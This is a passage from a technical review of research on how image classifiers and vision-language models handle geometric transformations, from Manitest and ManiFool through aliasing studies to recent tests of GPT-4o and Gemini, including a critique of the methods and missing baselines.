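For photographs, Fawzi and Frossard used a more flexible distortion. They divided each image into cells and gave each cell its own affine transformation, controlled by the movement of regularly spaced points. The prior was a Gaussian in which nearby points tend to move together, so the warps bend the picture smoothly. They tested four networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. One of them, VGG-CNN-S, has substantially fewer layers than the other three.

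VGG-CNN-S scored 0.62, VGG-16 and VGG-19 both scored 0.68, and GoogLeNet scored 0.67. Fawzi and Frossard conclude that depth improves robustness and that leading networks classify photographs with under 70% confidence after even small warps.

Neither conclusion is secure, because the paper gives no score for the same photographs before warping. It also doesn't state whether Fawzi and Frossard excluded photographs that a network already misclassified. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues list GoogLeNet's ordinary ImageNet error as 31.3%, so it classified 68.7% of unwarped images correctly. A score of 0.67 therefore doesn't show how much the warps lowered the network's confidence.

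The same difficulty applies to the other networks. MatConvNet's *Pretrained models*, the download page of a MATLAB toolbox for neural networks, lists the errors of all four on unwarped images. Fawzi and Frossard do not say which copies of the networks they used, so the comparison is approximate.

| Network | Accuracy, unwarped (MatConvNet) | Nuisance score, warped |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-CNN-S | 63.3% | 0.62 |
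| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 0.68 |
| VGG-19 | 71.3% | 0.68 |
| GoogLeNet | 65.8% | 0.67 |

The paper does not give enough information to tell whether the experiment included every photograph or only those the networks had classified correctly. If it included every photograph, the warps may have done little damage, since the scores are close to the ordinary accuracies. If it included only correctly classified photographs, the warps did much more damage. One can't simply subtract the two columns, because a network's average confidence in the correct label need not equal its accuracy.

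The evidence that depth improves robustness is also weak. VGG-16 scores 0.06 higher than VGG-CNN-S, but it is 8 percentage points more accurate on unwarped images, so the gap may reflect general accuracy rather than resistance to warping. With only 200 images, a gap of 0.06 could be due to chance if the networks were tested on different photographs. VGG-19 has three more layers than VGG-16 but scores no higher.

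### Sampling the failures

A high average can hide serious errors, so Fawzi and Frossard also looked for the nuisances behind them. They wanted nuisances that are likely under the prior and also likely to make the classifier wrong. Bayes' rule combines the two requirements into a posterior distribution, the probability of each nuisance given that the classifier has made an error:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{error}, x) = \frac{\left(1 - p(\ell(x) \mid T_\theta(x))\right)\, p_T(\theta|x)}{1 - \mu(x)}.$$

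The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The paper writes it as an unspecified constant Z, but it is the chance of error averaged over the prior. This equals 1 − μ(x), where μ(x) is the image's nuisance score.

The simplest way to sample from this distribution is to draw nuisances from the prior and keep each one with a probability equal to the classifier's chance of error on it. This discards most of the draws when the classifier is good. If μ(x) is 0.99, only about one draw in a hundred is kept.

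Fawzi and Frossard used the Metropolis algorithm instead, which takes a random walk through the nuisances and spends more time where errors are likely. The algorithm works as follows, where the weight of a nuisance is the numerator of the formula.

1. Start from a random nuisance θ.
2. Propose a nearby nuisance θ′ by adding Gaussian noise to the parameters of θ.
3. Apply θ′ to the image, run the classifier and compute the weight of θ′.
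4. If the weight of θ′ is at least that of θ, move to θ′. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the weight of θ′ divided by the weight of θ, and stay put if the move fails.
5. Record the current nuisance and return to step 2.

For example, suppose the classifier has a 20% chance of error at the current nuisance and a 60% chance at the proposed one, which is half as likely under the prior. The weights are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.3, so the walk moves. From the new position, it would accept a proposal to go back with probability two-thirds. Over many steps, the walk visits each region in proportion to its total weight. The algorithm uses only ratios of weights, so the denominator cancels and doesn't have to be computed.

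The classifier's graded confidence helps guide the walk towards failures. When a nuisance raises the chance of error from 0.1% to 1%, the classification is still correct, but the walk will tend to move towards that nuisance and then on to actual failures. If the classifier returns only labels, every correct answer has weight zero, so the walk has no guidance until it reaches an error.

Failures may also lie in separate regions, with well-classified nuisances between them. A walk with small steps can then stay in one region for a long time and miss the others. Fawzi and Frossard illustrated the method on shifts of a single digit, where they could map the weight of every shift and see that the samples fell where the weight was high. They report no such check for the larger experiments. The samples from those experiments are reliable examples of errors, but a less reliable guide to how often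 each kind occurs.

### What the samples looked like

The posterior can include nuisances for which the classifier gives the correct label with low confidence. Fawzi and Frossard removed these and showed only images that the classifier mislabelled. For the digits, they chose the images at random from the remaining samples.

For MNIST, Fawzi and Frossard sampled failures of the most robust network, CNN-2 with a spatial transformer, under mild transformations. The network scored 0.96 under these transformations, but they still found distorted digits that it misclassified and a person would easily recognise. Relatively small transformations of one "2" changed the network's label to 7, 8 or 3, so it had several distinct weaknesses around the same image.

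The ImageNet samples include both understandable and strange errors. All four networks mistook a warped image of a kite (the bird) for a vulture. Two networks labelled a white wolf as an arctic fox, and the other two labelled it as a Samoyed dog. Each network gave a lampshade a different label: sea slug, necklace, soap dispenser or goblet. Fawzi and Frossard suggest that the networks make too little use of context, since the surroundings of a lampshade look nothing like those of a sea slug.

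These are errors even without baseline scores on unwarped photographs to compare them with. One doubtful example is a warped *Gyromitra*, a wrinkled mushroom, which three networks labelled a hen and the fourth a cock. Fawzi and Frossard write that the warped mushroom does look like a hen, so the prior may be at fault for allowing such a large change.

Fawzi and Frossard also used the samples to infer which features the networks rely on. In the wolf pictures, the warps that changed the label deformed the nose, so they concluded that the networks use the nose to tell these animals apart. This is a reasonable hypothesis from a few images, but the warps also moved other parts of the picture. Deforming the nose alone, and then other areas by the same amount, would test it.

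### Covering parts of a face

The last experiment used VGG-Face, a network that identifies people from photographs. The nuisance was three black rectangles, each with four parameters for its corners, or twelve parameters in all. Fawzi and Frossard ran the Metropolis algorithm for 1,000 steps, with proposals that moved the corners by about 5 pixels. They show samples for this network but don't give a nuisance score.

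Relatively small rectangles could change the identity the network predicted. It labelled a partly covered Aamir Khan as Craig Robinson, and a partly covered Daniel Craig as Anna Gunn. In many of the samples the rectangle covered part of the nose, so Fawzi and Frossard suggest that the nose is an important feature for this network too.

The prior was meant to favour small occlusions, but the printed formula barely does so. It makes the probability of a set of rectangles proportional to exp(−O/σ²), where O is the number of covered pixels and σ = 2,000. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, VGG-Face's standard input size, covering the entire face would lower the probability by only about 1%. Dividing by σ instead of σ² would strongly favour small rectangles, so the formula may contain a misprint. The errors in the published samples are still errors under either prior, but anyone repeating the experiment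 would need to know which one the paper used.

Fawzi and Frossard warn that intruders could exploit this weakness to pass as someone else. The samples do not show this, because the algorithm accepted any wrong identity, while an impostor needs a particular one. The rectangles were also digital edits, not worn objects. In their 2017 review, Fawzi and colleagues cite separate work in which eyeglass frames caused face-recognition systems to misclassify their wearers, which is more direct evidence that physical objects can have this effect.

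## ManiFool (2018) and later tests of the same claims

Kanbak and colleagues presented ManiFool at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition in 2018. It keeps Manitest's score but replaces the slow grid search with a faster search, which made a worst-case test on ImageNet practical. Other groups soon tested the same claims with their own methods.

### Following the gradient along the manifold

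Manitest needs only a classifier's labels, while ManiFool also needs the class scores behind them and the gradient of each score, which is the direction in pixel space in which the score rises fastest. ManiFool therefore works on neural networks but not on every classifier that Manitest can test.

Let g(x) be the score of the current label minus the score of a rival class, so the rival overtakes when g falls below zero. A step directly against the gradient of g, as in DeepFool, would add a pattern of noise that no shift or rotation could produce. ManiFool projects the step onto the image appearance manifold, which means that it keeps only the part a small transformation can achieve. If J is the matrix whose columns are the derivatives of the image with respect to each parameter, the step is

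$$u = -(J^\top J)^{-1} J^\top \nabla g(x).$$

The vector Jᵀ∇g(x) contains the rate at which each parameter changes g, and JᵀJ is the matrix Manitest uses to measure length. Multiplying the vector by the inverse of this matrix favours parameters that lower g a lot for a small change in the image. Suppose g falls by 2 per pixel of shift and by 1 per degree of rotation, while the image changes by 4 units per pixel and 1 unit per degree, and the two image changes are orthogonal. A plain gradient step would shift the image 2 pixels for every degree of rotation. The projected step shifts it an eighth of a pixel per degree, because rotation lowers g twice as much for the same change in the image.

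The search repeats the following steps.

1. Compute u at the current image.
2. Choose the step length that lowers g the most, and add a fraction of the previous step so that the search is less likely to get stuck.
3. Convert the result into a transformation in the group and warp the image with it.
4. If the label has changed, stop and combine all the steps into one transformation. Otherwise, return to step 1.

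ManiFool runs this search separately for each of the most probable rival classes and keeps the smallest transformation. It measures a transformation's size by adding up small pixel distances along a direct path from the original image to the transformed one. This estimate tends to be too high because a shorter path may exist.

Kanbak and colleagues compared the two searches using 1,000 MNIST training images and a CNN with two convolutional layers. They measured the size of both methods' transformations along the direct path, so these scores cannot be compared with the 2015 scores.

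| Transformations | ManiFool score | Time per image | Manitest score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts (2 parameters) | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotations (3) | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Shifts and scale (3) | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
| Shifts, rotations and scale (4) | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

Both methods search for a minimum on the same network, so the lower score is the more accurate one. For shifts, ManiFool overestimates the minimum by 9% and is barely faster than Manitest. With four parameters, it is nearly ten times faster and its score is within 1% of Manitest's. The smaller gap doesn't prove that ManiFool gets more accurate with more parameters, because Manitest searches only the points on its grid.

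### Depth and invariance on ImageNet

With the faster search, Kanbak and colleagues tested seven ImageNet networks on 5,000 validation images: AlexNet, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers, and VGG networks with 11, 13 and 16 layers. They describe this as, to their knowledge, the first quantitative study of how networks trained on ImageNet handle geometric transformations. The nuisance paper had already scored four such networks under local warps, so the new part was the worst-case measurement.

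Within each family, the invariance score rose with depth for both similarity and affine transformations. This agrees with Manitest's result on CIFAR-10, but deeper networks in these families also tend to be more accurate, so the test doesn't separate depth from accuracy. Across families, neither depth nor the number of parameters predicted the score well. ResNet-18 scored below the shallower VGG-16, and VGG-16 scored below ResNet-50, which has fewer parameters.

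Kanbak and colleagues also measured average-case robustness on the same scale, as the distance at which random transformations change the label half the time. The two measures were correlated but ranked the networks differently. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 were more robust than the VGG networks to random transformations, but this advantage did not fully carry over to the worst case.

The link with depth does not extend to noise added to the pixels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to test two ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet, which is much like AlexNet. Changing CaffeNet's prediction took an average perturbation of 0.27% of the image's norm. GoogLeNet, which is deeper and had a lower test error (31.3% against 42.6%), needed only 0.19%. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but the result shows that a deeper, more accurate network doesn't always resist noise better.

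### Training on the worst transformations

Manitest had shown that random data augmentation could make SVMs more invariant. *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Image Classification* (Fawzi, Samulowitz and colleagues, 2016) replaced the random transformations with ones chosen to worsen the current classifier's performance.

The paper motivates the method with a classifier that distinguishes a vertical line from a horizontal one. The classifier adds up the pixels on the vertical training line and subtracts those on the horizontal one. On a 5 × 5 image, a centred vertical line scores 5 − 1 = 4. If it moves one pixel sideways, it scores 0 − 1 = −1 and the label changes. If it moves one pixel up, it still scores at least 3. Adding sideways shifts of this line to the training set would therefore help, but adding upward shifts would do almost nothing.

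For real networks, the method looks for the affine transformation that raises the training loss the most, with each of the six parameters limited to 0.25. It takes five small steps, treating the loss as linear in each. During training, each image has a 30% chance of being replaced by its transformed version.

| | No augmentation | Random | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (5,000 training digits), test error | 1.84% | 1.58% | 1.03% |
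| MNIST, Manitest score | 1.62 | 1.68 | 1.98 |
| Small-NORB, test error | 6.80% | 6.49% | 4.02% |
| Small-NORB, Manitest score | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Small-NORB contains images of 3D objects in five categories. On both datasets, random augmentation barely raised the invariance score, while adaptive augmentation clearly raised it and reduced the error. The method limits the raw parameters, which is a weakness because Manitest had shown that equal parameter changes can alter an image by very different amounts.

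ManiFool avoids this problem because it measures a transformation's size by how much it changes the image. Kanbak and colleagues used it to fine-tune a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with affine transformations that changed the predicted label. After one extra epoch (one pass through the training set), the invariance score on test images rose from 1.13 to 1.78. An epoch of random transformations with the same median size raised it to 1.55, about two-thirds of that gain, and an epoch of ordinary images gave 1.10. Fine-tuning with ManiFool also made the network more robust to random transformations, but lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 0.6 percentage points. ManiFool produced both the training images and the final scores, so an independent attack would be a stricter test.

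### How the lab presented the findings

Frossard gave a talk titled *Robustness of classifiers* (Frossard, 2017) at Google Zurich on 19 January 2017. Frossard argued that the success of deep learning should not be mistaken for deep understanding, and called for "in-depth study of classifiers' performance", showing the warped photographs and partly covered faces from the nuisance paper as motivation. Most of the talk was about added noise, including universal perturbations, which are single patterns that change a network's label for most images.

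In their review that November, Fawzi and colleagues concluded that deep networks were more invariant than shallow classifiers but still not robust, even to a severely restricted set of transformations. They based this partly on Manitest and the nuisance paper. They also noted that the stability guarantee for scattering transforms covers the features but not the label a classifier assigns to them. They called designing deep networks with provable guarantees for the whole classifier a fundamental open problem.

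### Outside tests of rotations and shifts

The first large independent test appeared within weeks of the review. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, credited Manitest as the first work they knew of to show that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used fixed limits of up to 30 degrees for rotations and up to about 10% of the image's width or height for shifts, rather than a geodesic distance. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift on each image and counted the network as correct only if it labeled all of them correctly.

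| Accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of all 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

These results confirm the early papers' main claim on stronger networks, and they include the baseline accuracy that the nuisance paper lacked. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only 5 points under a random transformation but 73 under the worst one. Losing parts of the image doesn't explain the failures. When Engstrom and colleagues padded the ImageNet pictures with black so that nothing left the frame, worst-case accuracy fell even further, to 15.4%.

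The gradient search found few of the failures. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random transformation, because the loss has many local peaks where the search gets stuck. Engstrom and colleagues therefore questioned how close ManiFool comes to the true minimum. ManiFool uses a different search, which adds momentum and considers several rival classes, and its results came within 9% of Manitest's on MNIST. But Kanbak and colleagues made no such check on ImageNet, so their ranking of networks there could partly reflect how easily a gradient search gets stuck on each one.

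The benefit of data augmentation depended on the dataset. Training on random rotations and shifts raised worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 95.8% on MNIST and from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised worst-case accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 10 points. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised ImageNet worst-case accuracy to 52.8% with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. This supports the idea behind adaptive augmentation, and the method needs no gradient search to find its transformations.

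Training a network to resist small adversarial changes to its pixels did not protect it against rotations and shifts. An MNIST network trained this way had a worst-case accuracy of 1.2% under those transformations, compared with 26.0% for the standard network.

### Why a one-pixel shift can change the label

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested a much smaller change by moving 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel and counting how often the most probable label changed. When they shrank each picture and placed it on a black background, the rate approached 30% for some networks. When they instead moved the crop taken from a full-size picture, which is closer to how the networks were trained, the rate was about 6% for three networks from the PyTorch library. They did not search for harmful shifts, so these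 rates measure average-case failures.

Azulay and Weiss traced the problem to subsampling, in which a network shrinks its feature maps by keeping only every second (or third, or fourth) response. If a feature detector responds only at one exact position, moving the picture by a pixel can put that response between the positions the network keeps, an effect called aliasing. One of the networks, InceptionResNetV2, reduces the resolution by a total factor of 60 along each axis, so exact invariance should hold for only one in 3,600 shifts.

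This weakens Fawzi and Frossard's explanation that pooling produced their networks' invariance, because pooling layers usually subsample too. It also complicates their finding about depth. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the features of successive layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time for early layers and more often for deeper ones. Both results can be true, because Kanbak and colleagues compared whole networks under much larger transformations. Adding layers may help against a large rotation while subsampling makes the label less stable under a tiny shift.

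Azulay and Weiss also argue that augmentation teaches a network to ignore shifts only in images similar to its training images. They give an SVM with data augmentation as an example of this partial invariance. The same combination had done surprisingly well in the Manitest paper, but its scores there came from training images, so they may overstate how well the SVM would handle shifted versions of new digits.

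### Shifts and rotations on recent classifiers

Many recent vision systems use transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tested transformers from the XCiT family on ImageNet with cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one. As in Manitest, they looked for the worst case, but they measured accuracy over a fixed grid of shifts instead of the distance to the first failure.

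| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-case accuracy, whole-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 50.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 69.9% |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 70.9% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 81.3% |

The alias-free versions filter out fine detail before each subsampling step and modify other layers that respond to absolute position. They need more computation but lose almost no accuracy under the worst shift, which is strong evidence for Azulay and Weiss's diagnosis. The two versions of XCiT-Small have nearly equal accuracy but very different invariance, a cleaner example of this than any in the 2015 paper. XCiT-Small lost less accuracy than XCiT-Nano, though both have 12 layers, so something other than depth must explain the difference.

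Making a network robust to shifts does not make it robust to other transformations. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that changing the pooling stage made networks much more robust to shifts but gave no significant benefit for rotation or scaling. Every version lost accuracy steadily as the rotation increased to 20 degrees.

Gains from training can also be small. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) describes a training penalty that encourages a network to rely on the same parts of an image before and after a transformation. The penalty raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.69 percentage points under rotation, 0.63 under affine warps, 0.85 under scaling and 0.03 under shifts. Accuracy on unchanged images fell by 0.12 points.

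### Multimodal models

Vision-language models give text answers to questions about images, so a test of invariance checks whether the answer stays the same when the image is transformed. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images cyclically and horizontally by up to 16 pixels and rotated them by 30 degrees in either direction. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, on 560 images from NaturalBench, a set of simple-looking questions that models often get wrong.

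A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time, and at least one of the shifts changed it for 19% of images. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 7% and 17%. At least one of the two rotations changed GPT-4o's answer for 15% of images and Gemini's for 16%. But some NaturalBench questions depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, so the shifts are clearer evidence that the problem found in 2015 persisted in much larger models.

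Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that models were much more likely to be right on images where their answers were stable, so an unstable answer from a given model can be a useful warning of an error. This is consistent with the early claim that accuracy and invariance are separate properties, because that claim was about differences between classifiers.

None of these studies of recent models computed Manitest's score or the nuisance score, so their results can't be compared with the scores from 2015 and 2016. Those earlier scores were measured on particular networks, most of them small by current standards.

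Other recent tests measure whether a model notices a rotation, which is a different ability. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 99.5% of the time on photographs but only 75.6% on handwritten characters from 50 scripts, where guessing would give 50%. In *RotBench* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 99% of upright images correctly but only 5% of upside-down ones. The nine open models in *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) detected 84.2% of object rotations on average, but were close to chance when judging the angle.

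A model can fail these tests and still be invariant. If it labels a dog correctly at every angle, its label is invariant to rotation, whether or not it can detect that the picture is upside down.
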